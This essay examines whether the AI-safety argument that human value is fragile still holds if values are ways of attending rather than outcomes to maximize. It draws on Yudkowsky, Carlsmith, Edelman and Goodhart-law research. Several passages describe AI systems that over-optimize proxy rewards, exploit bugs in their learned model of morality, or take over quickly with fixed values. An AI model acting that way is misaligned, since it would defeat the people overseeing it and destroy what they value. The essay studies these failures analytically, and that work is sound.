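# Is human value still fragile if values are ways of attending rather than outcomes to maximize?

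## The fragility claim and the attentional account in outline

Value fragility is the claim in AI safety that if a very capable system pursued a slightly wrong version of human values, the resulting future would have almost nothing good in it. People who argue this usually treat a value as something like a score on states of the world. Since 2021, a small group of researchers has been working on a different account, in which a value is a way of paying attention when choosing. It isn't obvious that the fragility claim carries over to this account.

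Suppose someone values honesty with her friends. We can describe her as ranking worlds by how much truthful exchange they contain and acting to bring about a higher-ranked one. Speaking truthfully is then only one means to that end. She could also coach her friends to be more truthful or drop the evasive ones, and if one lie would lead to ten frank conversations, telling it would bring about a higher-ranked world.

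The other description is about what she looks for while she is talking. The example comes from Edelman's *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (2021), which points out that "honesty" is always short for something more specific. One person attends to what she feels about each thing under discussion and lets the feeling show. Another watches for false impressions that a listener might take away, and prevents them. Edelman describes someone who opens up to a friend about a struggle, after which the friendship feels closer and the friend is unexpectedly helpful. He treats these benefits as evidence that honesty belongs to a good friendship, not as the purpose of honesty. They don't imply anything about how much honesty the world ought to contain.

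### Objectives, proxies and optimizers

An objective is whatever quantity a search or training process pushes up. A utility function is a particular kind of objective: it gives every possible outcome a number. An agent with a utility function U picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome x is under the action a:

EU(a) = Σ P(x | a) · U(x), summed over all outcomes x.

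An outcome target is a ranking or score over states or histories of the world that an agent tries to maximize. Histories are included because someone may care how the world reached a state as well as the state itself. A proxy objective is the target an optimizer actually gets, which approximates what people value.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer as something that takes a probability distribution over states of the world, a target function and a number k for optimizing power, and produces a new distribution. When k is zero, the distribution stays the same. As k grows, the expected score on the target never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on states whose score is close to the maximum. The definition doesn't specify a mechanism, so a person, a company or a trained network could all fit it.

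Their simplest example is a railway junction where two trains approach and an AI agent controls two switches. The humans and the agent score the four possible settings like this:

| Setting | Human value | Agent's proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn, and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four settings. One optimizer that Cross and colleagues describe multiplies the probability of each state by e^(k × score) and then rescales so that the total is 1. If the four settings start out equally likely, expected human value is 0.5. Optimizing the proxy at k = 1 lowers it only slightly, to about 0.49. At k = 10, the crash has a probability of about 70%, and expected human value falls to 0.26. An optimizer of the same power using the true scores would have raised it to about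 0.87.

The example is contrived, since its one error falls exactly on the worst state. Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how often training would produce one. But the junction shows why people who worry about fragility worry about power as much as error, since a mistake that is nearly harmless in a weak optimizer can be ruinous in a strong one.

### Why alignment describes values as utility functions

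AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, took its picture of values largely from economics. The theory of revealed preference infers what people want from what they choose. Paul Samuelson, who introduced it in 1938, warned that nothing in his paper addressed welfare, but many fields still came to use choices as a measure of benefit. Edelman wants to replace this practice but acknowledges why it has lasted. Choices carry fine-grained information and show what people do when something is at stake, regardless of what they say about themselves. They also cover every part of life and leave simple records, such as purchases and votes.

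Treating values as outcomes to maximize is also mathematically attractive. If someone's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, a theorist can model that person as if they were maximizing a utility function. AI researchers already thought of rational agents as maximizing expected utility, so it was natural to suppose that a person has such a function and that a machine should be built to learn it.

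Training methods push in the same direction because they need a number to increase. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of model outputs and say which is better. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments by giving each output a single score, and then adjust the chatbot so that its outputs score higher. The reward model is a proxy objective in the sense above.

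Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common this picture is. They read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 87% used utility maximization, openly or implicitly, 82% used preferences in place of values, and about 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. The exact figures call for some caution, because the search began from four well-known papers, most of them about learning from human feedback, which maximizes a reward by construction, and the annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. Still, if the share using utility maximization is anywhere near 87%, people in the field can easily mistake an argument about maximizers for an argument about values.

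### The two positions and their origins

The fragility claim is that human value has many parts, and losing even one can remove nearly all the worth from a future that satisfies the rest. If so, a powerful optimizer with a slightly wrong description of human values would produce a future with almost nothing of worth.

The fragility claim goes back to Yudkowsky's (2009) blog post *Value is Fragile*. His best-known illustration is a mind that has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom, and so replays one excellent experience forever. He claimed that "more than one possible 'single blow'" would be fatal, not that every error would be. He presented the post as a conclusion whose supporting arguments are spread over about three quarters of his earlier writing on the blog.

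Later versions of the fragility claim differ from Yudkowsky's by including optimization in the claim itself. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith 2024) takes fragility to mean that a small difference between two sets of values usually leads to an important difference in outcomes once something optimizes for them hard enough. This leaves open whether the other outcome is worthless or merely different. Yudkowsky's headline sentence predicts that any future lacking a "goal system" with detailed inheritance from human morals will be worthless, and it doesn't mention maximization. He brings in maximizers to defend that claim, arguing that most possible "expected utility maximizers" would settle on the best option found so far and repeat it. Someone who rejects the picture of values as outcome targets therefore still has to answer his headline claim, though it loses some of its support.

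On the attentional account, a person's values are the criteria they attend to when finding and choosing among options, provided they regard attending in that way as part of living well and not merely as a means to a result. Acting on a value means looking for certain things and responding to them, and the person need not be trying to increase any total.

Edelman calls any such regular criterion an attentional policy. Watching the road while driving is one, but people do it to avoid crashing, so it doesn't count as a value. A policy is constitutive when the attending is itself part of living well. Edelman also thinks attention shapes choices before they are made. Someone who makes a witty remark to colleagues chose it over silence, but had earlier decided to look for witty things to say, and Edelman thinks the earlier decision reveals more about the person.

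Edelman's 2021 draft is about welfare economics, social choice and recommender systems, and didn't begin as a reply to Yudkowsky. His complaint is that people often choose things that don't serve them. His background is in designing online services, where he originated the idea of "time well spent" as a metric, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) brought the account to AI alignment. Drawing on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, the paper defines a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in a shared context of choice. Each value is written on a values card. "Honesty" becomes at least three cards, including "Honest Exchange", which directs attention to precise phrasings, details that do justice to the topic, and openings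 for the other person to share what they know. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans to collect such cards. The participants also judged which values were wiser, and these judgments link the values into a "moral graph".

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, the most recent and broader statement, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that neither utility functions nor plain written principles have enough structure to distinguish a value from an addiction or a slogan. They propose "thick models of value", which are representations with built-in assumptions about what can count as a value. Attentional policies are one of several examples. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

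There is little overlap between the two lines of work. Klingefjord and colleagues discuss over-optimization in two paragraphs. This is optimizing a proxy so far that true value falls while the proxy score keeps rising. They expect their account to make it less likely, partly because constitutive attentional policies are closer to what people really care about than goals or preferences are. That may be so, but the fragility claim is that even a close approximation of human values isn't good enough, so their argument doesn't yet answer it.

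### Where attentional values might sit

"What if values are ways of attending?" is really more than one question, because attentional values could enter at different points:

- They describe what people value, while an AI still maximizes some outcome.
- They make up the target on which developers train an AI.
- They are how the AI itself chooses.

None of the works above draws this division. It is new here, and so are the inferences about fragility that go with it.

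Suppose the attentional account is only a description of people. Edelman and colleagues sketch an arrangement close to this, in which an AI intermediary acts for a large group of consumers and pays suppliers according to their measured contribution to the customers' flourishing, "as expressed in their own values". Those values are attentional, or at least thick. But suppliers paid this way have an incentive to raise a number that is only a proxy for flourishing. A strong enough optimizer could find ways to raise it without increasing flourishing, as at the railway junction. The paper lists resistance to manipulation among its open questions. The fragility argument seems to lose very little force here, because a correct theory of what people value doesn't by itself change how the AI pursues it.

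Klingefjord and colleagues define an alignment target as a data structure that "can be turned into an objective function" for training, so training would still optimize an objective. However, the score would measure how well a reply fits a values card in a given context, rather than how good the resulting world is. An error in that score needn't amount to a wrong ranking of futures. Whether this makes the target safer depends on how strongly training optimizes the score, and on whether the score tracks real attention to the criteria or only text that looks like it.

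If the AI itself chooses by attending, it might have no ranking of futures to get wrong. Such an assistant would look for places where its words could mislead someone and correct them, much as the honest friend does. The Meaning Alignment Institute, where Edelman and Klingefjord work, moved in this direction with a December 2024 post on "model integrity". The post starts from the idea that people may want compliance from an assistant but integrity from a co-founder. A follow-up, *Model Integrity and Character*, recommends training a model to have a strong, stable character that it can be true to, and concedes that the idea needs more empirical work.

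Training on an attentional target doesn't guarantee a system that chooses by attention. A model could learn to produce replies that fit the values cards while something else drives its choices, and a model might also acquire a way of attending without ever training on the cards. A system that chooses by attention could also care about results. Edelman and colleagues imagine AI negotiators that make commitments to one another based on their values, and they take those values to carry information about both the outcomes an agent cares about and the norms it will follow. Such an AI might still have an outcome target, and the fragility argument would apply to that target.

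## The argument that value is fragile, premise by premise

Whether the fragility argument applies to an AI depends on the argument's assumptions, which Yudkowsky never set out in order. *Value is Fragile* consists mostly of a conclusion, three examples and short replies to objections, and it relies mainly on the examples to persuade readers.

### Three minds with one part missing

Each example describes a mind that has nearly all of human value but lacks one part of it. The first lacks boredom and replays one experience forever. The second knows which feelings people enjoy most, but not that the feelings are supposed to be about something, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The last lacks only a concern for subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is less sure of this example because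 he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

None of these minds is hostile or stupid, and each succeeds at what it is trying to do. The objection that a superintelligence would notice its mistake therefore fails, because by its own standard it hasn't made one.

A better reply is that boredom would come back because it is useful. Any agent that doesn't know everything has to try new options as well as use the best one it has found, so perhaps every intelligent agent ends up with something like boredom. Yudkowsky answers this in *In Praise of Boredom*, another of his blog posts, by describing a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it would use a lot of resources to look for better ways to harvest material and make paperclips. As it found fewer improvements, it would search less, and eventually it would just repeat the best method it had found. People want a steady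 supply of new things even when novelty brings no further gain, and efficiency alone wouldn't give a machine that desire.

This seems right about the paperclip machine, but boredom may matter less to people than Yudkowsky thinks. One commenter on the post asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's, since plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way for years. Carlsmith has friends who would endorse endlessly repeated bliss, or life in a machine that supplies experiences without contact with reality. On Yudkowsky's view, their ethics would destroy all value. Yudkowsky's examples show that a future can meet most of his standards and still be worthless by the others, but they don't show that everyone shares those standards.

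The same post gives a reason to think the fragility is limited. Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and says that losing any one of them would destroy most of the expected value of the future. But he adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few, "we might even want to be friends". This suggests that mistakes are dangerous for a handful of values and that a lot of variation in the others is tolerable, which is a much weaker claim than that any slight error is fatal.

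### The premises

Getting from the examples to a prediction about AI requires several further assumptions. The reconstruction below combines Yudkowsky's argument with the later versions that mention optimization.

| Premise | Content | Does it mention outcomes? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Complexity | What people value has many parts and no short description. | No |
| 2. Outcome form | A ranking or score of outcomes can capture what people value. | Yes |
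| 3. Approximation | A powerful agent ends up with a ranking that is close to the right one but not identical. | Yes |
| 4. Search | The agent searches a vast space of possible futures for the one that its ranking puts highest, and brings it about. | Yes |
| 5. Divergence | Near that maximum, the two rankings no longer agree, and the future that the agent picks lacks something people value. | Yes |
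| 6. No compensation | If one important part is missing, having more of the others doesn't make up for it. | Yes, but only as things to judge |

If all six are true, the resulting future has little or no worth.

The premise about compensation is in a sense about outcomes, since it compares futures and implies that some of them are worthless. But it doesn't require that anyone be trying to maximize anything. A person could accept it while thinking that values are mainly about how to treat the people in front of you.

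*Complexity of value*, an article on the alignment wiki Arbital, shows why the search premise matters. It describes an agent that cares about happiness but not about freedom. While the agent is weak, it may well give people more freedom, because a little more freedom tends to make them a little happier. Once it is powerful enough, it can create more happiness in other ways, such as producing a huge number of brains set to maximum happiness, and it no longer has a reason to give people freedom. Its goal is the same in both cases, so its good behaviour while weak is little evidence of what it would do later.

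Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, made the same point about current systems on the Clearer Thinking podcast. He thinks slight deviations in training can become very large when the AI is smarter, which is easier to defend than the claim that they will. Carlsmith gives an informal version of the mathematical case for divergence but says it isn't airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why two similar rankings stop agreeing.

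### Complexity without fragility

People often confuse the complexity of value with its fragility, perhaps because Yudkowsky argues for both. Complexity is a claim about how much information it takes to describe what people value. Arbital illustrates it with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake. The list includes consciousness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom and novelty, and there is no obvious way to derive most of these from the others.

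Finding out the truth is different, according to the same page, because it may have a small core, a preference for hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped people to find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes, and this gave them enough of the core to work out general relativity much later. If value has no such core, an AI that handles three kinds of moral problem well may still fail on a fourth.

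Arbital also describes someone trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The person objects that relationships have to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each correction adds something the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

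All of this makes an error likely, but it doesn't show how much value the error would destroy. Arbital lists fragility as a further proposition, on which an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might produce 0% of the value rather than 95%. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* similarly separates complexity from fragility. It argues from complexity that a randomly chosen AI is very unlikely to have human values, and from fragility that a badly built one might turn us into "blobs of perpetual orgasm".

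A toy calculation, which isn't from any of these sources, makes the gap easier to see. Suppose value has ten parts and an agent has a fixed stock of resources to divide among them, with r₁ going to the first part, r₂ to the second, and so on. In one version, the parts add up, with diminishing returns on each:

V = √r₁ + √r₂ + … + √r₁₀

In the other version, they multiply:

V = r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀

In both versions the best policy is to give every part a tenth of the resources. Now give the agent a faulty formula. Either it leaves one part out completely, or it counts that part half as much as it should (a coefficient of ½ in the sum, an exponent of ½ in the product). The agent maximizes the faulty formula, and we score the result by the correct one, as a percentage of the best achievable value:

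| | One part counts half as much | One part left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts add up | 99% | 95% |
| Parts multiply | 84% | 0% |

The two versions have the same number of parts and take about the same amount of information to describe, but only the version in which parts multiply is fragile, and only when a part is missing altogether. So complexity isn't sufficient for fragility. It isn't necessary either. If value had just two parts and they multiplied, it would be about as simple as value could be, yet an agent that knew about only one of them would produce nothing of worth.

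Much depends on whether the parts of human value multiply. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think that on many moral views they do, at least roughly. In their example, a life that goes well in every respect except for severe depression may be closer in value to an ordinary life than to the best lives people now have. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. Even a future better than three quarters of the others scores only about 0.034.

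This gives some support to the no-compensation premise, but only to a weaker version than Yudkowsky needs. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure futures against the best one that humanity could feasibly reach, and they say a future might fall far short of that standard and still be wonderful in absolute terms. Losing most of what was possible is bad, but it needn't leave "almost nothing of worth".

Katja Grace argues in *But exactly how complex and fragile* that the usual examples of fragile value all leave some value out entirely, as a person might if they tried to write down what matters and forgot consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. Machine learning systems that learn faces from examples don't usually make that kind of mistake. The faces they generate are slightly off but still look like faces. Grace expects that an AI that learned human values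 from examples would also get them slightly wrong, and that the future it produced might be much better than worthless.

The toy calculation supports Grace's argument, but it makes the favourable assumption that the agent knows what counts as each part. Suppose the agent has learned a concept of friendship that fits every example in its training, and then finds something that fits the concept equally well but is easier to produce than friendship. It would judge that it had left nothing out, while we would see that a whole part was missing. A commenter on Grace's post raises roughly this worry, that a maximizer would look for bugs in its model of human morality and exploit them. Her argument therefore works only if slightly wrong concepts are still only slightly wrong at the maximum, and the divergence premise is that they are not.

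### Fragility between any two agents

Yudkowsky compares human values with everything else, while Carlsmith's definition covers any two agents, A and B. The worry is that A's ideal future would be poor by B's standards even if their values differ only slightly "on reflection", meaning after some idealized process has turned each agent's messy attitudes into a consistent set of values that it endorses.

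Carlsmith also suggests a version that leaves out reflection and compares two value systems directly. An AI that fills the universe with paperclips is just as much of a problem if it would have preferred staples after thinking for longer.

In this general form, the argument applies to humans as well as machines. Carlsmith asks what would stop classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, from dividing into groups with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. If value is fragile, each group's ideal universe might be worthless to the others. He extends the worry to a single person over time, since reading a book or falling in love can slightly change someone's values. He doesn't accept this conclusion, and expects that a great many people, if they controlled the future, would make it far better than one filled with paperclips.

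That is a reason to suspect the premises, but it doesn't refute them. Someone who believes them can reply that nobody has ever had the power to optimize a galaxy, so we can infer little about this case from our experience of getting along with each other.

Another possible reply is that people would come to agree if they reflected enough. Carlsmith treats this as a separate issue. He uses the name "extremely non-convergent reflection" for the claim that small psychological differences between two people lead to at least somewhat different values on reflection. Value could be fragile even if this claim is false, since many starting points might lead to the same values, and values slightly different from those might still be disastrous. The claim could also be true without value being fragile, if people ended up with different values but found each other's ideal futures perfectly good. You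 should expect almost anyone else's ideal future to disappoint you only if value is fragile and reflection is extremely non-convergent.

Carlsmith guesses that small variations on one person would often reach the same values. When he tries to imagine the ideal futures of various other people, he wouldn't be surprised to find them pretty great. He describes this imagining as hazy, so it is weak evidence, but the arguments for fragility at this level of generality don't rest on much more.

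He also gives cases in which the fragility claim is false. One agent wants there to be at least one paperclip, and another wants as many paperclips as possible. The first would be completely satisfied with the second's ideal universe, but the reverse doesn't hold, so fragility can fail in one direction only.

Suffering-focused views are another exception. People who hold them mainly want the future to be free of suffering, and most things an AI might fill the universe with, such as paperclips or rocks, don't suffer. According to the general argument, a universe optimized for the wrong values will be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. That is terrible only by the standards of someone who wants much more than a random arrangement would provide.

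The exception that matters most for AI is niceness. If A cares to some extent about how things go by B's standards, A's optimization will produce some of what B wants. But A's concern has to be strong enough to affect what A does, since a person can wish every ant well and never act on it. A also has to know what B wants, and the resources A is willing to devote to B have to be enough to satisfy B.

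All the agents in these examples could have outcome targets. Even a perfect maximizer with somewhat different values from ours need not produce a worthless future, since the result depends on what its values are. So rejecting outcome targets is not the only way to resist the fragility claim.

### How hard the agent optimizes

Carlsmith isn't convinced by the usual view that a superintelligence with any values at all will optimize to the extreme. On that view, extreme optimization is just what it looks like for a very powerful agent to want something, but he thinks wants might differ in some way besides the power of whoever has them. He considers it a substantive hypothesis that nearly all sophisticated agents will end up maximizing a utility function. The standard support for it comes from coherence arguments, according to which agents who don't behave like maximizers will work against themselves.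 Carlsmith doesn't think these arguments justify much confidence, and some of an agent's values may not concern outcomes.

He also thinks the paperclip maximizer has misled people because it has special features that are easy to overlook. It values each additional unit of resources as much as the last, cares about all of space and time equally, and wants only one kind of thing. An AI that could get 99% of what it wanted from a small amount of resources would have much less reason to fight over the galaxies. But Carlsmith concedes that if any part of an AI's values would always favor having more resources, that part may eventually determine how the AI uses most of them.

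Fragility doesn't require extreme optimization when the goal is making paperclips, because even a half-hearted effort produces very little that people want. But that goal is much more than slightly different from human values. Carlsmith's more realistic case is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest with slightly odd concepts of all three. In ordinary situations it would behave much like an AI with the right concepts, and it isn't clear how much optimization it would take for their behavior to differ significantly.

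If the agent's values are nearly right, the argument depends on an extreme search to make the small difference matter. An agent with very wrong values can do great damage without such a search, but then the approximation premise is false and the argument is no longer about slight errors. Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid extreme search, including "soft optimization", in which a system is designed to stop short of the maximum. If one of these methods works on very capable systems, the search premise fails even for AIs that have outcome targets.

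Grace has a related doubt about timing. The standard examples imagine an AI that takes over quickly and keeps its first set of values forever. If AI systems gain influence slowly and people can keep modifying and replacing them, the question is whether people correct the errors faster than the systems gain influence. She points out that the world is already full of imperfectly aligned forces, such as corporations and political competition, and that laws and social pressure restrain them with mixed success. Carlsmith says he hasn't seen a strong argument that a future with many powerful agents would be safer than one with a single ruler.

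One of Yudkowsky's arguments doesn't require extreme optimization. In *Value is Fragile* he writes that valuable things appear because "a goal system that values them takes action to create them". If nothing with human values is left, nothing is working to make the future good, and it would turn out well only by enormous luck. This is plausible, but it applies only when human values are absent, and an AI with slightly wrong values would still be working towards most of what people care about. To show that such an AI produces a worthless future, Yudkowsky again needs the premises about search, divergence and compensation.

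### Premises that an attentional account could deny

Edelman, Klingefjord and their colleagues don't go through these premises, so what their account implies about each one is an inference from their definitions.

Klingefjord and colleagues have no reason to deny that human value is complex. They needed at least three values cards for "honesty" alone, so they probably think human value is at least as complicated as Yudkowsky does.

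The outcome-form premise is the obvious one to reject, and there are two ways to reject it. The stronger is to deny that any ranking of outcomes captures what people value. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some moral views can't be turned into a score, for instance because they leave some pairs of outcomes incomparable. The weaker is to accept that a ranking exists but deny that people use it to choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that a moral view can put a value on every outcome without always recommending the best one. The weaker denial may be enough, since a ranking is dangerous only if a powerful agent acts on it.

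The approximation premise still applies, but in a different form. An AI could learn a slightly wrong version of honesty. If values are ways of attending, the error would be in what the AI looks for when it chooses. It's an open question whether that would do as much damage as an error in how it ranks futures.

If an AI chose as the account describes, the search premise would be false of it. Someone being honest watches for false impressions and corrects them, without searching all possible futures for the most honest one. But this helps only if the AI itself chooses that way, rather than maximizing a score for how well people attend to their values.

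The divergence premise depends on the search premise because it describes what happens near the maximum. If an agent isn't searching for a maximum, a critic would need another reason to expect a slightly wrong way of attending to go badly wrong. One possible reason is that it might fail in unfamiliar situations.

The account does not affect the no-compensation premise. Someone who thinks values are ways of attending can still judge that a universe with one experience repeated over and over is worthless. The example of the unconscious optimizer may even be more troubling on this account than on Yudkowsky's. If attending to certain things is part of living well, then nobody is living well in a universe without conscious beings, however many discoveries the machines make.

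## When a small error in an objective causes a large loss

Researchers have tried harder to prove divergence near the maximum than any other premise in the fragility argument. They have found that some errors in an objective cause almost no loss, however powerful the optimizer is, while others that look just as small cause a total loss.

### Extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who has a goal G but can't measure it. She measures a proxy M instead, and allows only states of the world where M is at least some threshold c. Raising c selects more strongly for high values of M.

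The mildest failure is regressional Goodhart, in which M equals G plus random noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. The tallest candidates won't be the best players, because selecting for height also selects for whatever separates height from skill. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. But in their simple model a higher threshold still gives a higher expected G, so the regulator still gains, though less than M indicates.

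Extremal Goodhart is worse because the pressure moves the system into states unlike those where anyone observed how M and G were related. Sometimes the proxy was a simplification that worked well enough in the observed range, like a straight line fitted to data whose curve is too slight to notice. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as with a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was built for. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a chatbot example, in which a reward model may learn that longer answers are always better if they are better throughout the training data.

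Manheim and Garrabrant's list also includes causal failures, where the regulator's own intervention breaks the link (a teacher who alters grades raises the metric without teaching anyone), and adversarial ones, where other agents exploit the metric. The fragility argument relies mainly on the extremal kind. Carlsmith states it informally, in roughly these steps:

1. Within a limited set of options, the true utility function and a slightly wrong one are correlated.
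2. Extreme optimization searches a much larger set, where the correlation breaks down.
3. Learning that an option has the highest possible slightly wrong score therefore tells you nothing about its true score.
4. So you should expect the true score of a random option from the larger set, and if a random arrangement of matter is worth little to you, you will be disappointed.

Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a route for several stops and then split. Utilitarians and religious moralists agree about charity and theft, but if they followed their principles far enough, they would favor completely different universes.

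The steps from 1 to 3 need more support. A correlation can weaken without disappearing, and even if it disappears at the top of the range, the top may still be better than average.

### Misweighting, omission and counterfeits

Suppose value has two parts, a and b, true value is √(a × b), and an agent has 10 units of resources to divide between them. The best split is 5 and 5, which gives a value of 5. Now suppose the agent uses a proxy with the wrong exponents, or one that leaves out b.

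| Proxy | Agent's choice of a and b | True value | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a^0.5 × b^0.5 (correct) | 5 and 5 | 5.00 | 0% |
| a^0.6 × b^0.4 | 6 and 4 | 4.90 | 2% |
| a^0.8 × b^0.2 | 8 and 2 | 4.00 | 20% |
| a^0.99 × b^0.01 | 9.9 and 0.1 | 0.99 | 80% |
| a only | 10 and 0 | 0.00 | 100% |

As with the ten-part product, modestly misweighting the parts of an objective loses far less value than omitting one. The percentage lost also doesn't grow with the agent's resources. An agent with 10 million units and exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 would divide them in the same proportions and lose the same 2%.

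When an objective omits something valuable, the agent's power matters a great deal. Suppose the world starts with 2 units of a and 8 of b, for a true value of 4, and the agent moves resources from b to a as fast as it can. True value rises to 5 when the split is even, falls back to 4 when a reaches 8, and reaches zero when a reaches 10. Anyone who watched only the first few steps would have good evidence that more a means more value.

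So far the agent has known what counts as b. Let there also be a counterfeit, c, which is worthless but which the proxy counts as slightly better than b:

proxy = √(a × (b + 1.01c)), with a + b + c = 10

When c is absent, this proxy equals true value exactly, so no test without c could find the error. Once c is available, the agent puts 5 units into a, 5 into c and none into b. The proxy score rises from 5 to about 5.02, and true value falls to zero. The agent's formula includes every part of value, and no true value would have been lost if c had never been an option.

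This case is the closest of the three to what worries people about AI, and it shows why "a small error" is ambiguous. If a proxy is never wrong by more than ε in any state, maximizing it loses at most 2ε of value, because the proxy can be at most ε too high for the chosen state and ε too low for the best one. The counterfeit proxy has zero error in familiar states but an error of about 5 in the state the agent chooses, much as the railway proxy was wrong only about the crash.

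A large error can also cause little loss. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) considers a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. However large the constant is, the proxy ranks everything correctly, and optimizing it can't systematically reduce true value. The same paper reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found several possible patterns under optimization, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery, so an imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce a rise and then a fall.

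### When the proxy leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about objectives that omit some of what people value. In their model, a state of the world has L attributes, and human utility increases with each of them. A constraint limits which states are possible, so that beyond some point, getting more of one attribute requires giving up some of another. The human gives a robot a proxy for utility that depends on only some of the L attributes, and the robot changes the world to maximize that proxy.

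If this process settles on a state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum, because if any of a missing attribute remained, the robot could trade a little of it for more of something in the proxy. Whether that is tolerable depends on how low the minimum is.

Their main theorem covers the cases where it isn't tolerable. Choose any level of utility u, however low. Optimizing the proxy eventually takes the human below u if two conditions hold:

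- The states that are both possible and at least as good as u form a compact set. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, you reach something impossible or something worse than u.
- At least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

The result holds for any optimization method, provided that the robot reaches the maximum of its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a form of diminishing returns is enough to meet the compactness condition, where the extra utility from an attribute, relative to the extra resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. This assumes that utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and that each additional unit of an attribute always uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources.

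Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system that has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. The paper's plot shows true utility rising at first and then falling quickly. But if no attribute can go below zero, the formulas imply a limited loss. The system would choose about 7.1 for each attribute in the proxy and zero for the others, giving 14.1 out of a possible 20, a 29% loss. The theorem's arbitrarily large losses come from the assumption that an attribute left out of the proxy can keep getting worse.

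Whether losing boredom would be as bad as Yudkowsky thinks is therefore a question about value, which no theorem about optimization could settle.

The model also covers only one type of proxy. Cross and colleagues report an objection by Neth (2026), who thinks proxies that respond to every attribute in a simplified way are equally worth studying. The proxy with exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 is one of these, and it was nearly harmless.

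Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe changes to the model that remove the bad result. If the robot keeps every attribute missing from the proxy at its current level, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. It also helps if the human keeps replacing the proxy with one that covers whatever matters most at that moment, but the robot must not waste resources or change the world faster than the human can respond. They concede that it's hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

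### When the errors have heavy tails

A proxy can include everything of value and still contain errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a common safeguard in chatbot training works when the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is true value and X is the error. Developers subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. They hope that a model that stays close to the original will keep producing outputs that the reward scores accurately.

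Whether this works depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than exponentially. For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. The average error is 2, and one reply in a million has an error above 1,000. If training makes such replies a thousand times more common, the average error doubles to about 4, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006 because 999 replies in 1,000 are as they were before. The same increase from errors above a million requires a divergence of only about 0.00001. A model can therefore get arbitrarily high proxy reward, with almost no penalty, without becoming more useful.

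Kwa and colleagues get a similar result when they model optimization as keeping only the outcomes whose proxy score is at least t:

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

Here the error X and the true value V are independent, and extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values. As the test gets stricter, the average true value of the outcomes that pass it tends to the average over all outcomes. This is Carlsmith's conclusion with the missing conditions added. When the outcomes are replies from a chatbot, "all outcomes" means what the model would ordinarily have written, not random arrangements of matter. "Catastrophic" then means that the optimization achieved nothing, which is very different from a worthless future.

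If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, harder optimization of the imperfect proxy makes true value grow without limit. This is a fairly strong counterexample to the idea that extreme optimization of a slightly wrong objective always ends badly. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails, but they doubt that errors are independent of value in practice.

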